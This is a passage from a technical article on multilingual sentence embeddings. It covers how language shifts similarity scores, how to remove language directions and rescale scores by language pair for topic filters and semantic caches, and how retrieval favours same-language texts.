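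*Steering beyond Language* also plots the sentences in eight languages with t-SNE, which flattens embeddings into two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. The sentences group by language, with translations far apart. *CREST* (2025) shows a similar pattern for XLM-R, another general language model. Translated versions of the same harmful prompts in 11 languages form two clusters, each containing linguistically similar languages. Distances between clusters in such plots can mislead, so a numerical measure is more useful. *Steering beyond Language* also sorts the LLaMA embeddings into clusters automatically, and these clusters match the languages with a score of 0.569, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

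Encoders trained on parallel text should do much better. The study did not run the same comparison on one, so 36.2% is not an estimate of how often a normal filter would go wrong.

### Removing the language directions

*Steering beyond Language* also presents a repair that needs no further training of the model:

1. Collect 1,500 groups of translations, each with the same sentence in 15 languages, and run them through the model.
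2. Average the 15 internal states in each group and subtract the average from each of them. If $\mathbf{h}_i^{(m)}$ is the state for sentence $i$ in language $m$, this leaves $\mathbf{r}_i^{(m)} = \mathbf{h}_i^{(m)} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_i$. All 15 sentences mean the same thing, so what remains should mostly reflect language.
3. Find the 14 directions in which these remainders vary most, and store them as the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{B}$.
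4. For each new text, remove whatever part of the internal state lies along those directions: $\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{B}\mathbf{B}^{\top}\mathbf{h}$.

The model has many layers, and the researchers repeated this at every layer from the seventeenth onwards, with separate directions for each.

Under the three-part model, 14 directions are a natural choice for 15 languages because a remainder depends only on how the language's vector differs from the average of all 15. These 15 differences add up to zero, so they span at most 14 dimensions. In the study's experiments on English tasks, performance peaked when the researchers removed around 14 directions and fell slowly when they removed more.

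The repair had a large effect:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Finding translations, BUCC (4 languages paired with English) | 44.25 | 97.13 |
| Finding translations, Tatoeba (112 languages) | 12.95 | 47.85 |
| Finding translations, FLORES (about 200 languages) | 25.43 | 49.39 |
| Unrelated sentence outscores the translation | 36.2% | 10.1% |
| Average similarity of translations | 0.797 | 0.746 |
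| Average similarity of unrelated sentences in one language | 0.763 | 0.501 |
| Match between clusters and languages | 0.569 | 0.148 |

The first three rows are F1 scores out of 100. The BUCC result is the most striking, but it covers only four languages, all with plenty of text. Across the roughly 200 languages of FLORES, the repaired embeddings still score below 50.

The repair slightly lowered the average similarity between translations and lowered that between unrelated sentences much more, which widened the gap between the two averages from 0.034 to 0.245. The wider gap would make a filter built on these embeddings easier to tune, but a filter still using a threshold of 0.78 set before the repair would reject a translation of average similarity.

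Removing 14 random directions did not help, and strengthening the language directions instead of removing them reduced the BUCC score to almost zero. A simpler version, which finds the directions from each language's average embedding without using translation pairs, reached 90.91 on BUCC and 40.90 on FLORES. Its gain on FLORES was about two-thirds of the full repair's. This fits the earlier evidence that the effect of language is only partly a constant shift.

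Unlike subtracting a separate vector for each language, this repair does not require identifying the query's language. But it does require access to the model's internal layers, which commercial embedding services do not normally provide. It probably helps trained encoders less.

### The cosine gap in African languages

Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, used a measure that removes the shared part from the similarity scores. For $N$ translated sentences in two languages, the cosine gap is the average similarity of true translations minus the average over all possible pairs:

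$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \cos(\mathbf{s}_i, \mathbf{t}_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(\mathbf{s}_i, \mathbf{t}_j)$$

In the three-part model, the gap equals $c\,(1-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average topical similarity of all the pairs. Both $a$ and $b$ cancel out, so the gap can indicate a loss of separation in some language. It can't indicate a score shift, because it compares only pairs in the same two languages.

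Idris and colleagues measured the gap in similarity between translations and random pairs for 12 African languages. The average gap was 0.035 with AfriBERTa, 0.010 with AfroXLM-R and 0.004 with Serengeti. These language models were trained to fill in missing words and had no training for similarity. With Serengeti, a threshold between translations and random pairs would have to fall within a range 0.004 wide, even before allowing for variation from sentence to sentence.

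A model with such a small gap may still capture meaning. Idris and colleagues trained each model to find names in one language and tested it in another. AfriBERTa had the largest average gap but the worst results, with an average F1 of 0.35, compared with 0.52 for Serengeti. Within each model, however, language pairs with a larger gap tended to do better, with rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.60. When they pooled the three models, the correlation was −0.18. An operator can use the gap to find one encoder's weak languages, but it is unreliable for comparing encoders.

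### Topic directions inside language models

In the three-part model, a topic has the same direction in every language. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) provide a partial test of this assumption in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, using four general language models. For each of 72 words, such as "animal", they took sentences containing the word and a contrasting set in the same language. The difference between the model's average internal states for the two sets gives a topic direction. They repeated this in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin.

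Subtracting one set from the other removes both the part common to all texts and the part common to all texts in that language. If the three-part model were exactly right, the topic directions from different languages would have a cosine similarity of 1. Schut and colleagues found about 0.8, or an angle of about 37 degrees.

A topic difference that points 37 degrees away from the English one keeps 80% of its size when measured along the English direction. A filter with English examples would therefore lose about a fifth of the gap between on-topic and off-topic queries, on top of any shift in the scores. This is a rough estimate, because each direction comes from only about ten sentences per word, and small samples alone would lower the similarity. Schut and colleagues could also raise the similarity by adding a language direction (the difference between sentences in two languages), so the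 subtraction had not removed every trace of language.

The result is fairly encouraging for topic limits, since most of a topic's direction carries over between languages. But it comes from the internal states of general models, and all five languages have plenty of text. The similarity could be lower for a language with less, such as Tamil.

### Romanised and mixed text

Many people type Tamil, Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters, and many mix in English words. Parallel collections mostly contain text in the standard script, so they miss this kind of writing.

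*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports that general language models process romanised text and text in a language's usual script through largely separate internal units. This was true even for languages that the models translated well from both scripts. A model can therefore understand a romanised query and still represent it very differently from the same query in its usual script.

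In *Neither Here Nor There*, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) collected 21,139 sentences in three versions: English, Hindi in its own script, and a romanised mixture of Hindi and English. They tested how often encoders could pick the matching version of a sentence from 11 candidates. mBERT, a general language model, matched English sentences to the right Hindi version 72.3% of the time and to the right mixed version 55.7% of the time. Matching the mixed version with Hindi was even harder. In a t-SNE plot, the three versions formed separate clusters.

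This differs from the result for English and Chinese, where mixed queries lay close to the line between the two single-language versions. Script may explain the difference, because romanised Hindi gives the encoder text that resembles neither ordinary English nor ordinary Hindi.

Mazumder and colleagues also tested an encoder trained for similarity, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. It scored 22.08 on their own measure of alignment, below the 33.59 of IndicBERT-v2, a language model for Indian languages. The measure penalises differences between directions and between pairs of languages, so 22.08 does not mean the encoder found 22% of the matches. Still, training for similarity evidently did not produce balanced alignment for this kind of text. After further training to bring the embeddings of all three versions closer together, the score rose to 79.59.

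That training included all three versions because extra training on mixed text alone moved mixed text closer to English but ordinary Hindi further away when Mazumder and colleagues tested it. An operator who adapts an encoder to romanised queries should therefore retest it on standard-script queries afterwards.

*PolyRoute* (2026) gives another reason to test the two separately. It compares classifiers that route queries without using similarity scores. A classifier built on an English model got 84.6% right on romanised and mixed text but only 61.2% on text in native scripts. A multilingual one got 79.5% on the first and 77.3% on the second. Familiar letters and English words probably helped the English model, so its good result on mixed text was weak evidence of its ability in other languages. The multilingual classifier did worst, at 73%, on Arabizi, which is Arabic written with Latin letters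 and digits.

### What parallel text leaves out

Several of these studies use FLORES, which consists of professionally translated sentences in a formal style. Real queries can be much less polished; a customer might type four misspelled words on a phone.

Machine translation can also introduce errors. When Tan and colleagues trained their classifier on Singlish alone, it scored 50.9 on the Tamil part of RabakBench. Adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil versions of the same texts cut the score to 23.1. After reading some of the translations, they suspected that the language model's output had often lost the offensive meaning or got the context wrong. A bank's questions are easier to translate, but testing its filter only on translated queries could still give a misleading result.

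Tan and colleagues also asked native speakers to write test cases, including deliberately tricky ones. The finished classifier judged 85.5% of the Chinese cases and 79.5% of the Malay cases correctly, but only 40.7% of the 108 Tamil cases. Since 72 of the Tamil cases were unsafe, flagging every Tamil case would have been correct 66.7% of the time.

Parallel text also provides little evidence about off-topic queries. BGE-M3 gives Tamil translations an average similarity of 0.641, but that doesn't show how a Tamil question about lentils would score against the bank's English examples. A lower threshold would solve the problem if such questions score 0.3, but probably not if they score 0.6.

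Even for on-topic queries, a high average similarity can hide many failures. Suppose that Tamil versions of the approved questions average 0.75 and the filter refuses anything below 0.70. If the scores follow a bell curve, the filter refuses 16% of these questions when the standard deviation is 0.05 and 31% when it is 0.10. The similarity table from Tan and colleagues gives only averages, so it doesn't show how many questions a filter would refuse.

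Averaging over languages also hides failures. *Hierarchical Level-Wise News Article Clustering via Multilingual Matryoshka Embeddings* (2025) lists similarity scores between English and many other languages, including 0.819 for French, 0.823 for German, 0.828 for Italian, 0.751 for Hindi and 0.452 for Burmese. These five average 0.73, which is above a threshold of 0.7 even though the Burmese score is far below it.

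## What a similarity score means

The meaning of a similarity score depends on the encoder, the kind of text and the pair of languages. The same score can mean close similarity with one encoder and almost none with another, so a threshold of 0.8 does not set the same standard in every case.

### One threshold, six encoders

Tacheny compared six widely used encoders on the STS Benchmark, a set of English sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. The ratings run from 0 to 5, and Tacheny divided them by 5 to put them on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results on 1,379 test pairs:

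| Encoder | Rank correlation with ratings | Pairs scoring 0.8 or more | Share of those that people also rated 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% |

The encoders rank the pairs almost equally well, but some give much higher scores than others. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or more. A score near 0.8 corresponded to an average human rating of 0.70 to 0.76 for the first three encoders in the table, 0.63 for bge-base and about 0.2 for e5-base and gte-base.

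These figures imply error rates for a filter. Suppose a pair counts as on topic when people rate it at least 0.8, and the filter's threshold is also 0.8. With all-mpnet, the filter would refuse 48% of the on-topic pairs and accept 6% of the others. With gte-base, it would refuse almost no on-topic pairs but accept 79% of the others. An operator who tried both encoders at this threshold might conclude that gte-base can't tell topics apart, although it ranks the pairs slightly better than all-mpnet.

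Tacheny used only English text. *G-IdiomAlign* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect with two multilingual encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The paper matched idioms from different languages by comparing their English definitions. The two encoders ranked the 18,785 matches similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.784, but Qwen's scores were systematically higher. A fixed threshold therefore kept very different numbers of matches depending on the encoder.

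### How training sets the level

When embeddings all point in similar directions (anisotropy), even unrelated texts get high similarity scores. How much anisotropy remains after training depends partly on the contrastive temperature, a training setting.

Many encoders' developers divide the similarities by a temperature $\tau$ before computing the contrastive loss. With only one wrong answer, the loss is

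$$\log\big(1 + e^{-g/\tau}\big)$$

where $g$ is the right answer's similarity minus the wrong answer's. Suppose that the right answer scores 0.90 and the wrong one 0.85, so that $g$ is 0.05. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss is 0.47, and training will keep pushing the two apart. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss is only 0.007, so training has almost nothing left to correct. To reach the same low loss at a temperature of 0.1, the encoder would need a difference of 0.5.

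An encoder trained at a low temperature can therefore succeed with all its scores in a narrow band. If the underlying language model starts with crowded embeddings, training may never spread them out. Tacheny notes that E5's developers used a temperature of 0.01, which is consistent with 82.6% of pairs scoring at least 0.8 with e5-base. However, Tacheny did not retrain any encoder at another temperature, and the six encoders also differ in other ways.

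### Crowding in multilingual encoders

The evidence is mixed on whether embeddings are more crowded in a multilingual model than in a model for one language. We might expect more crowding because a multilingual model has to fit many languages into the same number of dimensions.

*An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) reports strong crowding in multilingual BERT, much like that in the English version. Reducing the crowding improved the model's judgments of sentence similarity. *Exploring Representational Disparities Between Multilingual and Bilingual Translation Models* (2023) compared translation models for one language pair with models for two pairs. In most cases, the multilingual models were slightly less crowded in the part that reads the source text and more crowded in the part that writes the translation.

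Trott and Rivière (2026), in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, found the opposite for models that read text. They compared 20 models for English or Spanish with four multilingual ones, mostly from the same families, and the multilingual models showed slightly more crowding. But they subtracted the average embedding of each sentence's words before measuring. This removes much of the shared part that raises the scores of unrelated texts, so the result is little help in deciding where to set a filter's threshold.

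None of these studies tested encoders trained for sentence similarity, and the differences between encoders in Tacheny's table are large even within English. An operator can't assume that a multilingual encoder needs a higher or lower threshold than a monolingual one, but can easily check by scoring a few hundred unrelated texts.

### Is cosine similarity arbitrary?

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that for some models, cosine similarity depends on an arbitrary choice that training does not determine.

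Their argument concerns recommendation models, which give each user and each item a vector and predict the user's interest from the dot product of the two. Take a user with the vector $(2, 1)$ and two films with the vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The predictions are 3 and 1, and the films' cosine similarity to each other is 0. Now multiply the user's second number by 3 and divide each film's second number by 3. The user becomes $(2, 3)$ and the films become $(1, \tfrac{1}{3})$ and $(1, -\tfrac{1}{3})$. The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the films' cosine similarity is now

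$$\frac{1 - \tfrac{1}{9}}{1 + \tfrac{1}{9}} = 0.8$$

If the training objective depends only on the predictions, both versions are equally good solutions, and the data give no reason to prefer 0.8 to 0. Steck and colleagues found that in one permitted solution every item has a similarity of 0 to every other item. A common alternative objective, which separately penalises large user vectors and large item vectors, gives a unique answer, but they point out that the answer may still not be meaningful.

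They proved this only for linear models. They expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties, but they did not test any. One remedy they suggest is to train the model on cosine similarity itself.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the proof but argues that the training objective is at fault. Requiring all vectors to have length 1 during training removes the ambiguity, because stretching one axis would change their lengths. Rescaling vectors to length 1 after training on dot products would not be enough, since the two versions in the film example would still give similarities of 0 and 0.8.

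Developers usually train text encoders directly on similarity scores, so the criticism applies less to them than to recommendation models. Tacheny's results also suggest that the encoders' scores aren't arbitrary, since six separately trained encoders order sentence pairs much as people do. But Bouhsine's reply doesn't justify a fixed threshold. Even after Tacheny rescaled every embedding to length 1, the share of pairs scoring above 0.8 ranged from 17.5% to 84.5%, depending on the encoder. Each encoder gives a pair a definite score, but the same score means different things in different encoders.

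*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) proposes replacing the cosine formula. Under the new formula, two vectors get the maximum score if their entries rank in the same order, even if the vectors point in somewhat different directions. Across 11 models, the new scores agreed with human judgments better than cosine similarity did. This could help a filter separate topics, but the operator would still have to find a threshold for each encoder.

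### Converting scores into human ratings

Tacheny's own remedy is to keep the encoder and convert its scores. For each encoder, Tacheny fitted an increasing function that predicts the human rating from the similarity score, using 5,749 other pairs from the STS Benchmark. The simplest of the three functions tested is an S-shaped curve:

$$g(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Fitting it means choosing $a$ and $b$ to minimize the squared difference between $g(s)$ and the ratings. With the invented values $a = 20$ and $b = -17$, a similarity of 0.80 becomes 0.27, and 0.90 becomes 0.73. Tacheny also fitted a more flexible curve and a step function.

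After conversion, a threshold of 0.8 had a similar effect with every encoder. People had rated 78.9% to 85.9% of the accepted pairs at 0.8 or more, compared with 29.0% to 73.4% before conversion. The shape of the function mattered little at this threshold. It mattered more at 0.9, because the S-shaped curve gave no test pair a score that high, so a filter using it would have refused them all.

The conversion function is increasing, so it keeps the pairs in the same order. Conversion makes it easier to choose a threshold and to keep it when changing encoders, but it doesn't make an encoder better at separating topics. Changing encoders will still alter some decisions, because any two of the six encoders ranked two pairs in opposite orders in 8.0% to 14.8% of comparisons.

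For the same reason, a single conversion function cannot correct for the effect of language on the scores. In the earlier example with a large language part, a Tamil question about a stolen card scores 0.61 and an English question about recipes scores 0.76. Any increasing function applied to both scores will leave the recipe question ahead. The bank would need a separate function for Tamil. To build it, the bank would need Tamil queries that people have rated against its English examples, and to use it, a way to tell which queries are in Tamil.

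The function also depends on what people were rating. Tacheny applied the functions fitted on the STS Benchmark to two other English datasets, SICK-R and STR-2022, whose raters judged how related two sentences were. The converted scores were too low for every encoder. With all-mpnet, whose original scores were fairly close to the ratings, conversion increased the average error on SICK-R from 0.041 to about 0.11. With gte-base, it reduced the error from 0.262 to about 0.07. The converted scores remained comparable across encoders.

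Tacheny suggests that the raters' instructions are the most likely cause, because two sentences can be related without saying the same thing. Topic limits depend more on relatedness than on similarity. A question about closing an account and one about interest rates have little in common, but both are on topic for a bank. The bank would do better to fit the function to its own queries, which its staff have marked as on or off topic, than to ratings of paraphrases.

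### Chats and searches at the same threshold

Even with a suitable encoder, a threshold that works for one kind of text may fail for another. A semantic cache stores a language model's past answers and reuses one, instead of generating a new one, when a new query is similar enough to an old query. Semantic caches are a good test of whether a threshold carries over because, like similarity filters, they compare short queries with stored ones and apply a threshold.

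Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, simulated a cache on 60,000 chat queries and 150,000 short search queries. Both percentages in each cell are shares of all queries:

| Threshold | Chat queries | Search queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% answered from the cache, 11.4% wrongly | 85.6% answered from the cache, 34.3% wrongly |
| 0.97 | 72.8% answered from the cache, 5.2% wrongly | 28.1% answered from the cache, 4.7% wrongly |
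| 0.99 | 36.1% answered from the cache, 2.7% wrongly | 10.9% answered from the cache, 1.4% wrongly |

At a similarity threshold of 0.80, the cache gave the wrong answer to about one in nine chat queries and one in three search queries. Raising the threshold to 0.97 lowered both error rates to about 5%, but the cache could then answer only 28.1% of the searches. The study did not look at differences between languages, so these errors show how often a fixed threshold can fail even without a change of language.

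Xin and Abouelseoud attribute the difference to search queries being short, which makes more of them look alike. The encoders also differ, with E5 used for the chat queries and GTE for the search queries. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because related versions of these encoders gave scores at about the same level in Tacheny's comparison. Another difference is that the chat data contains up to 23 paraphrases of each question, so a correct stored answer is usually available. An operator faces the same issue when the share of off-topic queries rises, because a filter with the same false acceptance rate can then let through many more of them in total.

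The absolute error rates are probably overestimates. People who checked a sample found that many high-similarity answers counted as wrong were usable. A cache also has to make finer distinctions than a topic filter. Questions about pausing a subscription and cancelling it need different answers, so confusing them is an error for a cache, but a topic filter should accept both.

The meaning of a score can also change over time. Xin and Abouelseoud studied customer messages sent to Comcast on Twitter between 2014 and 2017. They counted two messages as the same question if the company had sent nearly identical replies. Among messages whose best match scored between 0.80 and 0.97, 1.0% had a reusable answer in the earlier part of the period and 5.2% in the later part. Messages to Amazon's support account showed no such rise. A conversion function fitted to Comcast's early messages would therefore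 have been badly wrong for the later ones, even with the same company and encoder.

Word frequency can also affect similarity scores. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that BERT's embeddings understate how similar people judge frequent words to be, even when comparing uses of the same word in different sentences. They studied single words in a general language model, so the effect on whole queries in a modern encoder may be smaller.

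### Floors and ceilings for 21 language pairs

The pair of languages changes the scale too. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* measured this for LaBSE, Google's encoder for matching translations, as part of a study of how language models explain their answers in different languages. The researchers asked models the same questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese, which make 21 pairs of languages. They then estimated two scores for each pair:

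- The floor is the average similarity of unrelated sentences. The researchers took one sentence in each language from answers to different questions, and repeated this up to 10,000 times.
- The ceiling is a high score for translations. They had a language model translate up to 500 sentences in each direction and took the 90th percentile of the similarities, so about nine in ten translations score below it. They capped the ceiling at 0.98.

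The ranges below cover all 21 language pairs, for answers by Claude Opus 4.6:

| Questions | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions about general knowledge) | 0.157 to 0.381 | 0.912 to 0.968 |
| MMLU-ProX (academic multiple-choice questions) | 0.187 to 0.331 | 0.960 to 0.980 |
| SciBench (scientific calculations) | 0.292 to 0.352 | 0.980 |

On StrategyQA, unrelated sentences scored more than twice as high in one pair of languages as in another, but translations scored high in every pair. The language pair therefore matters most for low and moderate scores, where many on-topic queries will fall if they only loosely resemble an approved question.

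The floor also depends on the subject. On SciBench, it varied much less between languages, and the lowest floor was nearly twice the lowest on StrategyQA. Sentences from different physics problems are "unrelated" in the study's sense, but they share formulas and technical terms. For a bank, questions about tax law would probably produce a higher floor than questions about lentils. The operator should therefore estimate the floor with the kinds of off-topic queries it expects.

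The floor was far more stable with other encoders, differing between language pairs by no more than about 0.02 with BGE-M3 and 0.06 with MiniLM, a small encoder. BGE-M3's scores still aren't comparable across languages, because the upper end of the scale can vary between them. In the Singaporean tests by Tan and colleagues, BGE-M3 scored Tamil translations well below Malay ones.

The LaBSE measurements also contradict part of the three-part model, under which unrelated sentences should score higher if they are in the same language than if they are in different languages. In a separate set of six runs, the researchers also measured the floor for pairs of English sentences. In every run, this floor was in the lower third of the range for English paired with another language, or below that range. For example, on StrategyQA with answers by GPT-OSS-120B, the floor was 0.200 for English pairs and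 ranged from 0.182 to 0.268 for English paired with another language.

LaBSE therefore showed no preference for same-language pairs when the texts were unrelated. An English allow list that uses LaBSE could produce more false acceptances in some other languages than in English, whereas the three-part model predicts fewer.

### Rescaling by language pair

*Same Answer, Different Reasons* puts the language pairs on a common scale with the formula

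$$\tilde{s} = \frac{s - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

and sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. On this scale, 0 marks typical unrelated sentences and 1 a close translation.

Consider two queries from the StrategyQA measurements that both have a similarity of 0.60 to an approved question. One is in the language pair with the lowest floor and the other in the pair with the highest. The study lists the ceiling of every pair but gives the floors only as a range, so it doesn't show which ceilings belong to these two pairs. The calculation therefore uses the lowest and the highest ceiling for each:

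| | Ceiling of 0.912 | Ceiling of 0.968 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of 0.157 | $0.443 / 0.755 = 0.59$ | $0.443 / 0.811 = 0.55$ |
| Floor of 0.381 | $0.219 / 0.531 = 0.41$ | $0.219 / 0.587 = 0.37$ |

A threshold of 0.5 on the rescaled scores accepts the first query and refuses the second, whatever the exact ceilings are. A threshold on the original scores can't separate them, because both scored 0.60. Rescaling can also reverse their order. If the second query had scored 0.65, its rescaled score would be at most 0.51, still below the first query's.

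Within one language pair, rescaling cannot reverse the order of two scores, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same positive number. It can only create ties at 0 and 1. To check this, the researchers repeated their main comparison, which ranks answers within each language pair, without rescaling. The results matched to four decimal places.

Using one threshold on rescaled scores is therefore the same as using a different threshold on the original scores for each language pair. A rescaled threshold of $t$ corresponds to

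$$T = \text{floor} + t\,(\text{ceiling} - \text{floor})$$

For $t = 0.5$, this gives an original threshold of 0.53 to 0.56 for the pair with the lowest floor and 0.65 to 0.67 for the pair with the highest. The operator can calculate these thresholds without collecting on-topic and off-topic queries in every language.

The same procedure fixes the bank's filter in the earlier example, where the language part of the score is large. For Tamil queries against English examples, the floor is 0.40 and the ceiling is 0.70, so the stolen-card question's score of 0.61 becomes 0.70. For English queries, the floor is 0.70 and the ceiling is 1, so the recipe question's score of 0.76 becomes 0.20. A single threshold of 0.5 then sorts both questions correctly.

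Rescaling needs unrelated texts and translations for every language pair, but no human ratings. Machine translation seems good enough for the seven languages in the study. When the researchers replaced the translation model with one from another company, no ceiling moved by more than 0.013. They caution that this may not hold for languages with less text.

When both the queries and the examples were in English, the researchers estimated the ceiling using paraphrases instead of translations, because translating an English sentence into English returns the same sentence.

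The number of language pairs also depends on the stored examples. A bank that serves 30 languages needs a floor and a ceiling for each of 30 pairs if all its examples are in English, but for each of 465 pairs if it has examples in all 30 languages. If the examples are in several languages, the nearest-example rule requires the filter to rescale every score before choosing the best match, because scores against English and Tamil examples are on different scales. The centroid rule would require a separate centroid for each language, because an average across languages doesn't belong to any one pair.

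The filter must also identify the language of each query. If it applied the wrong floor in the StrategyQA example, a query that should score at least 0.55 could score 0.41 or less, and the filter would reject it. It is most likely to make this mistake with short queries and queries that mix languages.

Even with the right language, rescaling aligns only the two ends of the scale. According to the paper, a score in the middle, such as 0.5, may still mean different things in different language pairs. A topic filter's threshold usually falls in that middle range, so the operator would still need to test it on real queries in the languages that matter most.

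## What retrieval experiments show

Search experiments test directly whether an encoder ranks texts by topic or by language. Researchers put passages in many languages into one collection, search it with a query in one language, and count how many of the top results are in each language. Many encoders show a same-language preference, scoring two texts in the same language higher than two equally related texts in different languages.

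### One question, ten languages

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *LANGSAE EDITING*, built such a collection from Belebele, a set of reading passages and questions professionally translated into many languages. They took 488 passages in ten languages, 4,880 in all, and searched them with 900 questions in each language. Every question has ten correct passages, one in each language. The languages are equally represented, so if one dominates the results, it isn't because the collection contains more of it.

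They looked closely at the Chinese questions, using multilingual-e5-large, one of Microsoft's multilingual-E5 encoders. For each question they took the 20 highest-scoring passages, removed the correct ones and counted the languages of the rest. On average, the top 20 contained:

- 17.0 irrelevant passages in Chinese
- 0.4 irrelevant passages in the other nine languages combined
- 2.6 correct passages

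At least ten of the 20 retrieved passages must be irrelevant, because only ten passages are correct. But an encoder unaffected by language would find all ten correct passages and fill the other ten places evenly across languages, with about one irrelevant passage in Chinese.

Given one question in Chinese about where the Amazon's water comes from, the encoder ranked the Chinese passage about the Amazon first. It ranked Chinese passages about a dam, the Vikings, the Indus Valley civilisation and UN peacekeepers in Haiti next, all above any version of the Amazon passage in another language.

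On average, 7.4 of the ten correct passages missed the top 20, so they scored lower than the 17 irrelevant Chinese passages in it. A minimum score low enough to admit them would also admit those 17. In the three-part model, this happens when the language part is larger than the topic gap.

The encoder still recognised topics across languages. At most one of the 2.6 correct passages can be in Chinese, so at least 1.6 were in other languages, compared with 0.4 irrelevant passages in those languages. So about four in five of the non-Chinese passages in the top 20 were correct. This suggests a shift in scores more than a loss of separation between relevant and irrelevant passages.

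### Two ways to score a ranking

The main measure in these studies is nDCG@20 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which rewards correct passages more the higher they rank. The usual formula first adds up

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{20}\frac{\text{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where $\text{rel}_i$ is 1 if the passage at rank $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. A correct passage counts 1 in first place, 0.5 in third and 0.23 in twentieth. Dividing by the highest possible total gives a score from 0 to 1.

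When there are ten correct passages, a list that includes only the Chinese one and ranks it first scores 0.22. A list that ranks all ten below ten irrelevant passages scores 0.55. Kim and colleagues measured 0.34 for Chinese questions and 0.73 for English ones using multilingual-e5-large.

Jang and colleagues add a measure of how well an encoder finds correct passages in other languages. Ordinary recall@20 is the share of a query's correct passages that reach the top 20. Their version counts only the correct passages $R_q$ that are not in the query's language, and averages over all queries $Q$:

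$$\text{TLR@20} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\frac{|\,\text{top}_{20}(q)\cap R_q\,|}{|R_q|}$$

Recall can differ greatly between languages. On a collection of European Parliament speeches in six languages, multilingual-e5-large had a recall of 0.302 for English queries, but only 0.095 for speeches in the other five languages.

### Switching off language features

Kim and colleagues tried to remove the same-language preference by editing the embeddings. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an embedding as a list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the embedding from that list. The method has four steps:

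1. Train the autoencoder on the embeddings of about 96 million text segments in the ten languages. It converts the 1,024 numbers of each embedding into 262,144 features, of which at most 4,096 are active for any one text.
2. For each language, find the features that are active in at least 99.9% of its texts. A feature that is active whatever the text is about probably reflects the language and not the topic.
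3. To edit an embedding, set to zero the features that are this common only in its language, and also those that are this common in two or more languages.
4. Rebuild the embedding from the remaining features and rescale it to length 1.

Editing an embedding takes about 0.04 milliseconds, compared with 0.8 for computing it from the text. An operator could therefore edit the stored embeddings of a large collection without processing the documents again, but would need to know the language of each document.

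Kim and colleagues also tried two simpler changes for comparison. These are the average nDCG@20 scores on Belebele and on XQuAD, a similar set in six languages:

| Version of multilingual-e5-large | Belebele | XQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.536 | 0.714 |
| General correction for anisotropy | 0.539 | 0.716 |
| Autoencoder with no features switched off | 0.541 | 0.720 |
| Autoencoder with language features switched off | 0.653 | 0.861 |

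On Belebele, the score for Chinese questions rose from 0.340 to 0.695, and the number of irrelevant Chinese passages in the top 20 fell from 17.0 to 5.3. The top five passages for the Amazon question were now all about the Amazon, each in a different language.

### What the comparison suggests about the cause

The general correction removes the few directions that dominate the embeddings, regardless of language. It hardly changed the average, as we would expect from the three-part model, so crowding of the embeddings doesn't seem to cause the same-language preference. But the correction raised Chinese from 0.340 to 0.418 and lowered Arabic from 0.485 to 0.419, so the dominant directions probably carry some information about language.

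It is less clear that the language features are the cause. When Kim and colleagues switched off only the features specific to one language, the Belebele average fell to 0.518, below the original score. If the three-part model were right, removing the language part alone would be enough to raise the score. The score improved only when they also switched off features common to several languages. They suggest that these common features reflect shared scripts or similar ways of splitting words into tokens, but this is a guess.

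The method is also sensitive to its settings. Switching off features active in at least 99.7% of texts, instead of 99.9%, reduced the average to 0.482. At 99.5%, the average was 0.087 and search practically stopped working, presumably because the edit removed meaning as well as language.

The full method raised the Belebele average of another encoder, jina-embeddings-v3, only from 0.540 to 0.543. This encoder started at about the same level as multilingual-e5-large, so a low score on this test can have causes other than the language features that the method removes. For example, both encoders did very badly on Belebele's Russian questions, and editing barely helped. They handled Russian well on XQuAD, so the problem may lie in the Belebele data.

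### Subtracting the average language difference

SHIFT, from Jang and colleagues, also requires each document's language to be known, but it is much simpler because it only subtracts the average difference between the embeddings of translations and their originals. They estimated this difference from 533,000 machine-translated passages and corrected only the stored documents, so searches take no longer.

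Jang and colleagues tested six encoders with English queries on four collections, each with between six and 14 languages. These are the averages over the four collections, before and after the correction:

| Encoder | nDCG@20 | Recall in other languages (TLR@20) |
|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.633 → 0.737 | 0.540 → 0.694 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B | 0.737 → 0.752 | 0.691 → 0.730 |
| llama-nemotron-embed-1b-v2 | 0.608 → 0.618 | 0.574 → 0.586 |
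| embeddinggemma-300m | 0.758 → 0.765 | 0.728 → 0.751 |
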